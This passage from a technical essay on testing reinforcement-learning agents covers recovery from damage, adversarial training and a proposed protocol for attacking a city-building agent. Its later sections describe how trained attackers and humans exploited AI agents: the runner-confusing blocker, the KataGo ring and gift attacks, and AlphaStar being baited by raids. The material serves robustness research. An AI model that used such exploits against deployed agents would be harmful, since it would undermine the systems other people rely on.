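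The match in timing supports the idea that the policy learned during the trial, but a property can be readable from the memory without affecting the policy's actions. The memory readings also came from ordinary trials, so they don't show how the memory changed after a joint broke. Earle's network has no memory, so this method can't be used on it.

### A pen and a plush giraffe

Akkaya and colleagues also disturbed the real hand by putting a rubber glove on it, tying some of its fingers together, covering it with a blanket, and poking the cube with a pen and a plush giraffe. They report that the hand, which had not trained with any of these disturbances, could still perform multiple flips and rotations under all of them. OpenAI's announcement makes the stronger claim that the hand performed "most" moves, though not at its best. The researchers did not quantify these experiments, so readers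 cannot check which description is more accurate.

The robot hand was unreliable even when nobody disturbed it. In ten trials on the real robot, the best policy averaged 26.8 successful moves out of a maximum of 50, with a standard error of 4.9. If ten trials with pokes from a toy giraffe had varied as much, the standard error of the difference between the two averages would have been about 6.9, and only a change of roughly 14 moves or more would have stood out clearly. A film of a few successful moves shows that a poke doesn't always make the hand fail, but it can't show whether poking made the hand perform worse.

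Such demonstrations are still common. In *ARSTAG* (2026), an operator moves an object while a robot is reaching for it, and the robot adjusts and picks it up. The paper describes these recordings as selected examples and reports its success rate separately, from 40 trials. *LocoFormer* (Liu, Pathak and Agarwal, 2025) uses 50,000 simulated episodes per setting to measure how a walking policy adapts to unfamiliar physics, but presents the policy's response to a locked knee as a demonstration.

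Earle's uncounted attacks on power plants provide the same kind of evidence as the giraffe.

### Broken thrusters and robots that take over a mistake

Castan and Olivarez-Mendez (2026) give the clearest recent figures for reinforcement-learning agents in *Privileged Critic Training Enables Sensor-Free Thruster Fault Adaptation in End-to-End RL*. Their simulated robot floats on a flat surface and steers with eight thrusters and a reaction wheel. It must reach a target and stay within 5 centimetres of it for 50 consecutive steps. They damaged four thrusters at once, either at the start of a 400-step episode or at step 100, leaving each one weak, dead or stuck on. They trained three copies of each agent and ran 5,120 episodes per condition.

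| Agent | Success, damage from the start | Success, damage at step 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on damage, with memory | 70.2% | 64.7% |
| Trained on damage, without memory | 66.4% | 61.0% |
| Receives the exact damage as input | 82.4% | 75.5% |
| Trained without damage | 4.8% | 6.8% |

Sudden damage reduced performance by 5.5 percentage points for the agent with memory and 5.4 for the agent without it. A policy without memory can therefore cope with an unannounced loss almost as well as one with memory, at least if it has trained on similar damage. This makes it more plausible that Earle's network could respond sensibly to a missing power plant.

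Castan and Olivarez-Mendez conclude that damage in the middle of an episode is harder to handle even with perfect information, because the agent that was given the exact damage as input also did worse. But agents damaged at step 100 had only 300 steps left, while the others had 400. They had also flown undamaged for 100 steps, which may have helped. Giving both groups the same time after the damage would remove the first difference.

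*RoboRecover* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) collected 2,000 situations in which a simulated robot arm had gone wrong, for example by knocking an object out of place. The researchers recreated each situation by replaying the recorded actions that had led to it. Each policy then took over from the same point, with a full new allowance of steps to equalise the time. One policy succeeded 98.83 per cent of the time from a normal start but only 48.00 per cent from these situations. Another succeeded less often from a normal start (94.17 per cent) but more often from these situations (64.40 per cent).

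Li and colleagues kept only situations from which four reference policies had recovered in 2 to 18 out of 20 attempts, so these percentages do not estimate how often a robot would recover in ordinary use. This selection is sensible for comparing policies, because a situation that all or none of them can handle shows little about how they differ. But it would remove the most informative failures and successes from a measurement of how often an agent recovers.

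Selection also affects another of their results. On one of the two simulators, policies recovered from their own mistakes only 15 to 20 per cent of the time, while the best other policy recovered from the same situations 58 to 70 per cent of the time. Li and colleagues took these situations from runs that the original policy had failed, which partly explains its low score. A player who attacks only poor cities creates a similar bias, but in the agent's favour.

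An agent may recover well from one kind of disruption and badly from another. In *Imagining Recovery*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) disturbed robot policies at an early, a middle and a late point, with 200 episodes for each. After a collision with the arm, the policy X-VLA succeeded 60.5 per cent of the time, compared with 37.0 per cent for π0.5. After an object had moved, X-VLA did much worse than π0.5, succeeding only 6.2 per cent of the time compared with 43.8 per cent. Testing how an agent recovers from the loss of power plants would therefore not show how it recovers from the loss of roads.

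### A protocol for the city

A controlled version of Earle's test could begin with five agents, trained separately on 16 × 16 maps with different random seeds. Several agents are needed because training can turn out differently each time. Castan and Olivarez-Mendez found that, for some kinds of agent, success with one damaged thruster varied by more than 13 percentage points between copies.

Each agent builds 20 cities from an empty map, for 200 steps each. The researcher saves all of them, including the good ones, and continues each city in four ways:

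| Condition | What happens at step 200 | What it helps to measure |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | Nothing | Change that would have happened anyway |
| Random deletion | A program removes as many built tiles as the player does, at random | The effect of damage in general |
| Targeted deletion | A player chooses which power plants to remove | The effect of the player's choice |
| Fresh start | A program clears the map | The value of the surviving buildings |

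All four continuations run for another 200 steps, or about 26 years of game time. Comparing them distinguishes between several of the explanations for why a rebuilt city can be better than the original. The fresh start is also a check on the experiment, because it repeats the conditions under which the agents built the saved cities. With new random seeds, its average population after 200 steps should be close to the average for the saved cities.

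"Equal size" needs a precise definition. Randomly chosen tiles will often miss the power plants, so a difference between targeted and random deletion could come from the blackout rather than the player's skill. In cities with several plants, a fifth condition could remove the same number of plants at random. The player's choice of plant can't be tested in a city that has only one.

The program should record the step and tile of every edit, along with what stood there and what replaced it, so that other researchers could repeat the attack exactly. They could also give the same damaged city to a different agent, as Li and colleagues did with their robot arms, to find out whether the city was easy to repair or the agent that built it was good at repairing it.

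Before the first attack, the researcher has to fix the stopping rule and the number of cities, so that testing can't stop as soon as the results look favourable. The player attacks each city once and then leaves it alone for the full 200 steps, however good or bad it looks. The player may not try several attacks on copies and keep the best.

For the main comparison, let $\bar P$ be the average population over the last 50 steps, with $M$ agents and $N$ cities per agent:

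$$\Delta = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(\bar P^{\,\text{attack}}_{m,i} - \bar P^{\,\text{no attack}}_{m,i}\right)$$

Each attacked city is paired with its own untouched copy. The inner sum averages the results for each agent, because 20 cities from one agent are weak evidence of how another agent would behave. To estimate the uncertainty, the researcher can draw agents and their cities at random, with replacement, and recalculate Δ thousands of times. The researcher should report the depth of the fall, the recovery time and the probability of failure alongside Δ, since an attack could raise the average while ruining a third of the cities.

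The four conditions require 400 runs and 80,000 agent steps, far fewer than the 20 million steps Earle used to train on the Power Puzzle. The player has to make 100 attacks. Repeating the experiment on 32 × 32 maps would show whether damage has a different effect on maps larger than the training map.

A further series could vary the strength of the attack. *ADP* reports the largest push at which the robot still succeeds in more than 80 per cent of trials, averaged over four directions. For its best policy, this was 115.5 newton-seconds. The equivalent for cities would be the largest share of power plants that a player can remove from each city while at least 80 per cent of the cities still recover.

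## Agents trained with damage and human edits

The protocol above is meant for agents that have never trained with attacks. If a developer adds attacks to training, the agents will probably recover more often, but each recovery will be weaker evidence of a general policy, because an agent that has rebuilt a thousand blacked-out cities in training has already practised the task being tested. Such practice can matter a great deal. Castan and Olivarez-Mendez's robots rarely coped with broken thrusters unless their training had included them.

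To test such an agent for generality, a researcher needs a kind of damage that training left out. Suppose the researcher trains three groups of city-building agents for the same number of steps. The first group trains without damage, the second loses power plants during training, and the third loses roads. The researcher then removes roads from cities that each group has built, and records the share of cities that recover, $S$. The benefit that carries over from one kind of damage to the other is

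$$\text{transfer} = \frac{S_{\text{plants}} - S_{\text{none}}}{S_{\text{roads}} - S_{\text{none}}}$$

Suppose the first group recovered in 20 per cent of trials, the second in 50 per cent and the third in 80 per cent. The transfer would be 0.5, meaning that practice with lost plants gave half the benefit of practice with lost roads. A value near 0 would suggest that the second group had learned a routine for replacing plants, and a value near 1 would suggest that it had learned something more general about repair. The damage has to come from the environment because gym-city treats a player's edits during training as the agent's own actions.

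### Why starting states matter

Some of the theory of policy-gradient learning explains why practice on damaged maps helps. Suppose training episodes begin in states drawn from a distribution μ, while the tester cares about episodes that begin in states drawn from ρ, such as cities that have just lost a plant. Let π\* be the best policy, and $d^{\pi^*}_\rho(s)$ the share of its time that it spends in state $s$ when it starts from ρ. The mismatch ratio, which Agarwal and colleagues call the distribution mismatch coefficient, is

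$$D = \max_s \frac{d^{\pi^*}_\rho(s)}{\mu(s)}$$

It is large if the best policy spends much of its time in some state where training episodes seldom begin. For a policy stored as a table of probabilities, the ratio limits how badly the agent can do on the test:

$$V^*(\rho) - V^\pi(\rho) \;\le\; \frac{D}{1-\gamma}\, G(\pi)$$

The left side is the agent's shortfall from perfect play. $G(\pi)$ is the largest improvement in the training score that the gradient predicts for any change of policy, so it is close to zero once training has nothing left to correct. The argument has four steps:

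1. By the performance difference lemma, the shortfall is a sum of the gains from acting better in each state, weighted by how often the best policy visits that state.
2. The training gradient contains the same gains, but weighted by how often the current policy visits each state in training.
3. Replacing the second set of weights with the first increases the sum by at most the largest ratio between them.
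4. The current policy's share of time in any state is at least (1 − γ) times the probability of starting there, so μ can stand in for its visits.

In the five-tile game, for example, the test starts from `· Z Z Z Z` with four turns left. The best policy puts a plant on tile three, then roads on tiles one and five, and leaves the city alone on the last turn. It therefore acts once from each of four boards: `· Z Z Z Z`, `· Z P Z Z`, `R Z P Z Z` and `R Z P Z R`. Without discounting, and ignoring the turn counter, it spends a quarter of its time on each.

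| Where training episodes begin | Smallest μ on the four boards | D |
|---|---|---|
| Always on the empty board | 0 | Infinite |
| Half on the empty board, half on `· Z Z Z Z` | 0 | Infinite |
| Evenly on all 1,024 boards | 1/1,024 | 256 |
| Half on the empty board, half evenly on the four boards | 1/8 | 2 |

For a simple form of gradient ascent, Agarwal and colleagues prove that the number of updates needed to guarantee a given accuracy grows no faster than the square of $D$. Their bound is 16,384 times larger for the third row than for the fourth. Starting training equally often from every state keeps $D$ at or below the number of states, as *On the Convergence Rates of Policy Gradient Methods* (2022) notes, but a city map has an astronomically large number of states, so the bound on updates can still be very large.

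An infinite ratio means only that this bound gives no guarantee. The agent can still learn to handle a damaged board if it reaches one by exploring. An agent that picks among the fifteen actions at random reaches `· Z Z Z Z` in its first four turns about once in 2,100 episodes, and then has a one in fifteen chance of putting the plant on tile three. If half the episodes start on the damaged board, the agent no longer has to reach it by chance, although the ratio in the second row is still infinite. Witty and colleagues' agents, which began each game of Amidar with 50 random actions, benefited from more varied starting states in much the same way.

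*Low Variance Trust Region Optimization with Independent Actors and Sequential Updates* (2026) notes that a policy with some randomness in every state visits every reachable state with positive probability. Counting those visits instead of only the starting states makes the ratio finite, but it may still be enormous. In the corridor that Agarwal and colleagues use to show vanishing gradients, the ratio grows at least as fast as 4 to the power of the corridor's length.

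Not every algorithm depends on the ratio. Natural policy gradient, which rescales each update according to how much it changes the action probabilities, needs at most 2/((1 − γ)²ε) updates to come within ε of the best score, whatever the value of $D$. But this result assumes exact gradients and a policy stored as a table. For a restricted class of policies, Agarwal and colleagues' bound includes the ratio again, multiplied by the approximation error. Earle's agents used a network and noisy gradients, so the theory can suggest where they lacked practice but cannot predict how they would perform.

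The idea goes back to *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning* (Kakade and Langford, 2002), which introduced conservative policy iteration, an algorithm that changes the policy a little at a time. According to *Reinforcement Learning Reductions Analysis*, a page on Langford's website, the algorithm's guarantee depends on "an oracle to the optimal state distribution", meaning a source of the states that the best policy visits. In practice nobody has such an oracle, because knowing those states would require knowing the best policy, so a developer who destroys power plants during training is guessing at some of them.

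### An adversary that learns where to push

A developer can train a second agent to find damaging disturbances. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (Pinto, Davidson and colleagues, 2017) did this with simulated robots. One agent, the protagonist, controls the robot's joints. The other, the adversary, pushes on chosen points such as the feet, and its reward is the negative of the protagonist's. The protagonist learns for a while against a fixed adversary, then the adversary learns against a fixed protagonist, and the two keep alternating.

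Pinto and colleagues kept retraining the adversary because a protagonist could overfit to one that never changed. They also had to limit the adversary's force, because when it is too strong the protagonist always fails and learning becomes unstable. With no force at all, the method is ordinary training.

The adversary found some attacks that a person might also choose. When a cart balancing a pole was moving fast, the adversary pushed the pole in the direction of travel, so the cart had to speed up further to keep the pole from falling. Pushing the other way would have let the cart slow down and steady itself.

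For each task, Pinto and colleagues trained 50 policies with the adversary and 50 without. The best policy of each kind scored as follows when nobody disturbed it:

| Robot | Trained without adversary | Trained with adversary |
|---|---|---|
| Inverted pendulum | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Half-cheetah | 5,093 | 5,444 |
| Swimmer | 358 | 354 |
| Hopper | 3,614 | 3,590 |
| Walker | 5,418 | 5,854 |

Training with an adversary raised the scores of two of the best policies by 7 to 8 per cent and slightly lowered the scores of two others. The average reward across all 50 policies was higher with an adversary on each of the four harder tasks.

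They then froze the protagonists and trained a new adversary against each. The protagonists trained with an adversary did better, but Pinto and colleagues point out that these had already faced similar adversaries, so this kind of damage was not new to them.

Changing the robot's mass and the friction of the floor was a stronger test, because both had stayed fixed during training. For most combinations of mass and friction, the hopper and half-cheetah earned considerably more reward if they had trained with the adversary. These changes may still have affected the robot in much the same way as the adversary did. The method is based on the idea that a heavier body or a slippery floor acts like an extra force, and the protagonists had practised against extra forces. A jammed joint would have been less like anything they had trained against.

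### Building around tiles that somebody else placed

Developers of level-building agents face a problem similar to Earle's, because an agent can earn a high reward by memorising one good level and building it every time. In 2021, Earle and colleagues described an early remedy from research on procedural content generation via reinforcement learning (PCGRL). Each training episode starts from a random map, and the agent may change only a limited number of tiles. A low limit forces the agent to use what is already there, whereas a high limit lets it erase the map and build the memorised level.

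In *Scaling, Control and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning Level Generators*, Earle, Jiang and Togelius (2024) froze important tiles, such as the player's starting point and the exit door, at random positions during training, so that the agent had to build the rest of the maze around them. A designer can freeze tiles in the same way after training. They also varied the shape of the map between episodes, from 3 × 3 up to 16 × 16.

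The table gives average rewards for mazes with frozen tiles. Larger maps allow longer paths and therefore more reward, so the rewards are comparable only within a column.

| Training maps | Agent's view | 16 × 16 | 32 × 32 | Random shapes up to 32 × 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 16 × 16 | 8 × 8 | 22 | 59 | 6 |
| Always 16 × 16 | Whole map | 51 | −15 | −7 |
| Random shapes | 8 × 8 | 22 | 30 | 25 |
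| Random shapes | Whole map | −1 | −16 | −1 |

Training on maps of varied shapes helped the agents with a small view on larger maps of varied shapes, but it halved their reward on large square maps. Earle and colleagues expect longer training to close that gap, but they did not test this.

How much of the map an agent saw mattered at least as much. Agents that saw the whole map and trained only on 16 × 16 squares did best on that size and failed on larger ones. Earle and colleagues think these agents used the special tiles around the map's edge to work out their position, and then built a memorised level. On a larger map, the edge was not where it had been in training. An agent with a small view seldom sees the edge, so it has to improve each area using the tiles nearby. In a separate test with dungeon levels, the advantage of a small view was much less. On 32 × 32 maps, agents with a 3 ×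 3 view scored 548 and those with a full view scored 492.

These results don't show what the frozen tiles contributed, because every agent in the maze comparison trained with them. Measuring their effect would require a second group of agents that trained without them and then had to build around a designer's tiles.

### Several builders on one map

Another way to expose an agent to outside edits is to let other agents build on the same map. Earle, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Video Game Level Design as a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Problem*, trained up to three agents to build a maze together. The agents shared the same network weights and one reward. Each saw only a small patch around itself, and another agent could change parts of that patch.

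A team of three agents can make more edits than one agent, so in one comparison Earle and colleagues gave the single agent three times as many steps. They also calculated its reward only after every third step, to match how often the team received one. On 16 × 16 maps, the single agent earned a reward of 46 and the team earned 44. On 32 × 32 squares, both earned 125. On random shapes up to 32 × 32, the single agent earned 16 and the team earned 42.

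The size of this advantage is uncertain. Two of the paper's tables appear to cover the same setting, with one pass over the map and a 3 × 3 view, but their results on random shapes differ. The team of three earns 88 and a single agent earns 68 in one table, compared with 42 and 17 in the other.

Earle and colleagues suggest that agents may learn more robust policies by adapting to one another's noisy edits. However, the team also had three agents during the test, and three builders that start in different places can cover an awkwardly shaped map more easily than one, even if none is individually more adaptable. To separate these explanations, a researcher could have one agent from the team build alone, or with a partner it had not trained with. Unlike a partner with the same weights, a person might build in an unfamiliar style.

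### Practice that the test left out

*Learning Local Constraints for Reinforcement-Learned Content Generators* (Bhaumik, Togelius and colleagues, 2026) describes an approach close to the suggestion that SimCity agents should train from partly built cities. Its agents built levels for Lode Runner, a platform game in which the player collects gold. The Wave Function Collapse algorithm learned from existing levels which small patterns of tiles can go next to each other, and limited the agents to patterns that fit.

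Bhaumik and colleagues ran twelve experiments, training five models in each and generating 100 levels with each model. In half of the experiments, each training episode began with ten cells already filled, about 1.5 per cent of the level. After training, all the agents built from an empty level. Training with filled cells made little difference to the share of playable levels and slightly increased variety.

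They conclude that the agents had become more robust to the starting state. The results don't establish this, because the agents were trained with outside edits but tested without them, and never had to finish a partly built level after training. The training could have helped a lot on partly filled levels, or not at all, and still have made only a small difference on empty ones. Few cells were filled, so the agents may also have had little to adapt to.

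### Regrowth with and without practice

*Growing Neural Cellular Automata* (Mordvintsev, Randazzo and colleagues, 2020) offers a clearer comparison from outside reinforcement learning. It describes training a small network to grow a picture, such as a lizard, from a single cell. Every cell on a grid runs the same network and repeatedly updates its state based on its neighbours' states, much as in the Game of Life but with a learned rule. Training uses no rewards and adjusts the weights directly to reduce the difference between the grown picture and the target.

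They trained three kinds of model, which differ in the states that training covers:

| Training | What happened afterwards |
|---|---|
| Grow the picture from one cell | Some pictures exploded or decayed; others stayed almost stable or even regrew missing parts |
| Also keep the picture stable for a long time | Models often regrew some damage, although they had never trained on any |
| Also repair damaged pictures | Regrowth was much stronger, especially in the centre |

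To train the second kind, Mordvintsev and colleagues kept a pool of pictures from earlier runs and used them as starting states, so the model had to correct its own small errors as well as grow from one cell. For the third kind, they also damaged some of the pictures in the pool. Each step widened the range of starting states in training, as a developer would to reduce the mismatch ratio.

The partial regrowth of the second kind of model is better evidence of a general rule than the strong regrowth of the third, because the second kind was not trained to repair damage. Earle's city-builders resemble the second kind. They were not deliberately trained on bulldozed plants, so even unreliable recovery is informative.

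The comparison is limited because the two systems have different goals. A cellular automaton is trained to reproduce one fixed picture, so a good recovery restores what was there before. A city-building agent earns reward for any populous city, so it may do better by building a different city after the damage.

### Editing a level together with a person

In all these methods, a program supplied the disruptions during training. *Mixed-Initiative Level Design with RL Brush* (Delarosa, Dong and colleagues, 2020) instead let people edit levels with the help of agents that were already trained. RL Brush is an online editor for levels of Sokoban, a puzzle game about pushing boxes onto marked squares. After each edit, three PCGRL agents propose changes to the level. A fourth suggestion contains only the changes that at least two of the agents agree on. The person can accept a suggestion or ignore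 them all and continue editing by hand.

The agents therefore repeatedly have to continue from a level that someone else has changed. The person can set how much of the level around the latest edit the agents see and how many steps they look ahead, since a single step may be useless without the ones that follow it.

Delarosa and colleagues recorded 75 sessions over about two weeks, in which people accepted 308 suggestions. They had complete logs for 39 of these sessions:

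| | Playable level | Unplayable level |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted at least one suggestion | 9 | 8 |
| Accepted none | 2 | 20 |

By Fisher's exact test, chance alone would produce a gap this large only about 4 times in 1,000. But visitors chose whether to use the suggestions, and those who did also interacted more with the editor, so they may have been more determined to finish a level. Delarosa and colleagues note that the editor had no tutorial, and some visitors may have left before they found the suggestions. Randomly hiding the suggestions from half the visitors would have removed this self-selection problem.

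Even a randomised study would measure the person and the agents together, because the person can reject bad suggestions. To test the agents alone, a researcher could take each level from the logs just after a human edit, let an agent continue without supervision, and check whether the result is playable. Those edits would come from people trying to make a good level, so they would be a milder test than edits from a player trying to ruin one.

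## Human opponents and trained attackers compared

In January 2019 Grzegorz "MaNa" Komincz, a professional player of the war game StarCraft II, beat DeepMind's trained agent AlphaStar by repeatedly attacking the same weakness. AlphaStar had beaten him five games to nil a month earlier.

During the January game, MaNa repeatedly raided AlphaStar's base with a small force. Each time, AlphaStar turned its army back to defend the base, the raiders escaped, and the army set off again. MaNa noticed this reaction and kept provoking it while he built an army strong enough to win. AlphaStar's network had a memory, unlike Earle's, but it kept responding in the same way. A program that attacked at random would probably have missed this weakness, because a single raid did little harm.

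Korzekwa (2019), in *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans*, considers three reasons why the January agent lost to MaNa. It had to move a camera, whereas the December agents received information about the whole visible map at once, and it seemed worse at handling events on opposite sides of the map. It had also trained for only half as long. The third possibility is that the agents had always been easy to exploit and MaNa had now learned how. Korzekwa suspects that the camera and the shorter training mattered most. Agents with that little training had lost 94 per cent of their games against the ones that beat MaNa in December.

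DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019), the company's announcement of the matches, contains some evidence against both of Korzekwa's preferred reasons. After seven days of training, the camera version had a skill rating above 7,000, almost as high as that of a version without the camera restriction. But this rating came from an internal leaderboard where agents play other agents, so a weakness that none of them attacked would not have lowered it.

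MaNa's five defeats don't rule out that the December agents already had the flaw either. He faced a different agent in each game, so he could not count on a weakness from one game being there in the next. Running the same raids against the December agents would test this directly.

DeepMind's second *AlphaStar* announcement, in October 2019, presented a much-changed agent. It always used a camera and could take at most 22 actions in five seconds. It had also trained against "exploiters", agents meant to expose its flaws. It ranked above 99.8 per cent of active players, although MaNa could "still spot some of the system's weaknesses". The rank doesn't show whether training against exploiters had fixed the weakness to raids, because the agent played anonymously online and most opponents had no reason to look for a machine's habits.

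### An attacker that never stands up

In *Adversarial Policies*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) trained attackers to test finished agents. The victims were simulated robots that had learned two-player games by playing against earlier versions of their opponents. The researchers froze a victim's weights and trained a new opponent to beat it. This attacker could only move its own body. It had no access to the victim's weights and could not tamper with the victim's sensors.

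Because the victim's policy $\pi_v$ is fixed, the attacker can treat the victim as part of the environment:

$$T_\alpha(s, a_\alpha) = T(s, a_\alpha, a_v), \qquad a_v \sim \pi_v(\cdot|s)$$

Here $T$ gives the next state after both players have acted, $a_\alpha$ is the attacker's action and $a_v$ is the victim's. Finding an attack is then an ordinary reinforcement-learning problem with a reward for winning. Each attacker trained for 20 million steps, which took about eight hours on four processor cores and was less than 3 per cent of its victim's training.

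In one of the games, a runner tries to get past a blocker to a finish line. The trained attacker, playing as the blocker, never stood up. It lay on the ground in contorted positions, and the runner fell over without any contact. Gleave and colleagues then hid the blocker from the runner by replacing its position in the runner's input with a fixed, typical value:

| Blocker | Blocker's wins when visible | Blocker's wins when hidden |
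|---|---|---|
| Ordinary opponent | 47% | 78% |
| Trained attacker | 86% | At most 1% |

The runner played worse when it could not see an ordinary blocker, but its play recovered almost completely when it could not see the attacker. The attacker had therefore been winning by influencing what the runner observed, not by getting in its way.

Strange behaviour alone did not reliably beat the victims. Opponents that moved at random or lay still won less than 1 per cent of games against the runner, though they won 30 to 50 per cent of penalty shootouts in a football game. Trained attackers had mixed results in sumo wrestling between humanoid robots, where a player that falls over loses. The attacker learned to kneel in the middle of the ring, and one victim fell over in 88 per cent of games while trying to tackle it. Against two other victims, attackers did worse than ordinary opponents.

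Training the runner further against the attacker cut the attacker's win rate from 87 to about 10 per cent. Gleave and colleagues then trained a new attacker against the improved runner, and it won at least as often as the first one had originally, this time by tripping the runner up.

### A robot that freezes when somebody loiters

In *Observed Adversaries in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Lim and Soh (2022) found a similar weakness in a much simpler task. A delivery robot had to carry two boxes to a cart while a simulated human moved on the other side of a road that neither could cross. The robot received the exact position of everything, and the human's position was irrelevant to its task.

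With a simulated human who walked at random, the robots earned close to the maximum reward of 6. Lim and Soh then trained other simulated humans to reduce that reward. In a typical failure, the human loitered around a corner, and the robot froze on its way to the second box for the rest of the episode. The robots' average reward fell by up to 126 per cent. It could fall below zero because the robot lost 0.005 for each step. Some of these attackers also lowered the rewards of robots they had not trained against, and one reduced such a robot's average by 6.05.

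The random walker had covered only part of its side of the road, so the robots had seldom seen a human in some positions. Lim and Soh trained new robots with a human who walked in one direction for 5 to 15 steps at a time and so covered more ground. The attacks no longer had a visible effect. It is unclear whether Lim and Soh trained new attackers against these robots, as Gleave and colleagues did against their runner.

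No real person took part, but this disruption is plausible. People stand around near corners without meaning any harm, whereas few would lie down in a contorted position in front of a robot.

### The ring attack on KataGo

The robots that Gleave and colleagues attacked played below human level, so their weaknesses might have come from a lack of skill. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues therefore attacked KataGo, which plays Go far better than people do. In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid, and a player captures a group of enemy stones by occupying every empty point next to it. KataGo's network proposes moves and estimates who is winning, and a search then looks ahead. The number of "visits" per move measures how much it searches.

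The first attacker got KataGo, playing without search, to end the game too early. Wang and colleagues added a rule that prevented this and trained another attacker against the protected version. The new attacker learned to induce KataGo to build a large ring of stones, which the attacker then captured. For most of the game, KataGo estimated its chance of winning at above 99 per cent, and it often detected the danger only one move before losing the ring.

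The ring attack won 97.3 per cent of games against the unprotected KataGo at 4,096 visits, a setting at which KataGo is much stronger than the best human players. At ten million visits, which take over an hour per move, the attack still won 72 per cent of 50 games. Training the attacker took as much computing as one graphics processor does in 2,223 days, about 14 per cent of the amount used to train KataGo.

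The attacker is a weak Go player. *Human games*, a collection of game records from the project, includes two games in which a novice on the research team beat it. The attacker may have been at a disadvantage because it chose its moves as if its opponent were KataGo.

Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the team, studied the attacker's games and then used the ring attack without help from a computer. Pelrine won 14 of 15 games against a top KataGo-based program on a public Go server. Pelrine also won after giving the program a nine-stone head start, an advantage that would let a top player beat practically anyone.

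People adapted the attack to other programs better than the trained attacker did. Against Leela Zero, another strong Go program, the trained attacker won 6.1 per cent of its games without further training, and Pelrine won six out of nine. The two tests may have used different settings, so the numbers are not strictly comparable. Still, Pelrine seems to have understood the idea behind the attack, whereas the trained attacker had learned moves that suited KataGo's responses.

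Yet as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited the weakness before, although professionals and enthusiasts had used KataGo since 2019. A strong player has little reason to try a plan that would lose to a beginner.

### Defences that worked until somebody trained a new attacker

In December 2022 KataGo's developers began starting 0.08 per cent of its practice games from positions with rings. By May 2023 a new KataGo network could beat the original attacker in all 50 games using only 32 visits. Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker for a further 1,155 processor-days, and it won 47 per cent of games against the same network when the network used 4,096 visits.

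In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defences. The first was KataGo's continued practice with rings. For the second, they alternately trained an attacker and a defender for nine rounds, much as Pinto and colleagues had done with simulated robots. For the third, they built a Go program around a vision transformer, a type of network that can relate distant parts of the board directly. KataGo's usual network combines information from small neighbourhoods, and its developer had suspected that this caused the trouble with large rings.

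All three defences failed against newly trained attackers:

| Victim | Attack | Victim's visits | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | Gift | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds | Ring, from the last round | 65,536 | 42% |
| After nine rounds | Ring, trained separately | 512 | 81% |
| After nine rounds | Ring, trained separately | 4,096 | 4% |
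| Vision transformer | Ring | 65,536 | 78% |

The defences made attacks harder. The separately trained attacker used less than 5 per cent as much computing as its victim, but it almost stopped winning when the victim searched more. In the gift attack, KataGo needlessly gives up two stones and cannot take one back because a rule forbids repeating a board position.

The vision transformer's defeat suggests that the usual network design is not the cause. Tseng and colleagues think the likelier cause is self-play, in which a program learns only from games against itself. KataGo's developer explains why self-play would leave this weakness in a comment on *Beyond the Board*, an online summary of this research. Rings are rare in self-play, and they differ in size, in the state of the group inside, and in many other ways that affect how to play. The network therefore gets too few examples to learn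 how to handle them all, and what it learns from ordinary fights doesn't carry over well enough.

*Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2025), by Ju, Wu and colleagues, combines the two network designs to handle patterns that stretch across the board. Their network raised the win rate in full-sized Go from 53.6 to 60.9 per cent. After the failures of 2024, a convincing test of its defences would need an attacker trained specifically against it. The newest KataGo network that Tseng and colleagues attacked dates from May 2024, so their results don't show whether the 2026 version has the same weakness.

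### What each kind of attacker is likely to miss

A city's owner could test it with a player, with a program that bulldozes at random, or with a trained attacker whose reward is the negative of the population. The trained attacker would need a limit on how much it may bulldoze, because otherwise it would simply flatten the city. The three methods have different strengths:

| | Person | Random program | Trained attacker |
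|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Few attempts, guided by the agent's responses | Many attempts, mostly uninformative | Millions of attempts, often converging on one weakness |
| Cost | A person's time for every run | Very little | Hours to years of computing, then little per run |
| Repeatability | Poor, unless software records every edit | Exact, with the same random seed | Exact, with the same weights and seed |
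| Plausibility | Usually something other people might do | Often pointless | Legal, but sometimes bizarre |
| Bias | Towards familiar plans and visible faults | Towards whatever the program makes common | Towards the first weakness that earns reward |

A trained attacker's advantage over a random one can grow with the size of the game. *When Actions Disappear* (2026) describes attackers that remove some of the actions that agents trained by self-play can take. In a family of poker games, the trained attacker's advantage over random removal rose from 2.2 times in a game with 50 states to 4.8 times in one with 5,531. A city has far more states, so random bulldozing could easily miss the most damaging targets.

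Trained attackers search thoroughly but narrowly. KataGo's developer expects any one attacker to find, more or less arbitrarily, one or two of the many weak kinds of ring and miss the rest. Once an attack wins, training puts little pressure on the attacker to find another. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes a method called MADRID that uses quality-diversity search, which collects many different good solutions instead of a single best one. MADRID needs no training and makes no assumptions about how the tested agent works.

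A person can notice a habit after seeing it once and test it elsewhere, as the player who placed decoy wires in the Power Puzzle did, so people are good at turning a single failure into a general description. People can also learn attacks from a program, and Pelrine could replicate several of the later attacks on KataGo as well. But *Adversarial policies in Go*, the project's collection of attacks, notes that one of them is hard for people to learn because it requires more precision as KataGo searches more.

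A tester could combine the methods for the city. A trained attacker would look for damage the agent fails to recover from. A person would watch the recordings and describe the weakness, such as "it never rebuilds a plant at the edge of the map". A program would then create that situation in hundreds of randomly chosen cities and count the failures. The tester could tell from the count whether the description was correct and how common the weakness was.

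People can also serve as attackers during training. In *Robot Learning via Human Adversarial Games* (2019), Duan, Wang and colleagues let people disturb a robot's grip on objects while it was learning to grasp. The robot became significantly better at grasping than one that practised without an adversary. Testing whether people notice weak grips that a program would miss would take a different experiment, in which a person and a trained attacker each get the same number of pushes against the same finished policy.

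### Why one failure counts for more than many successes

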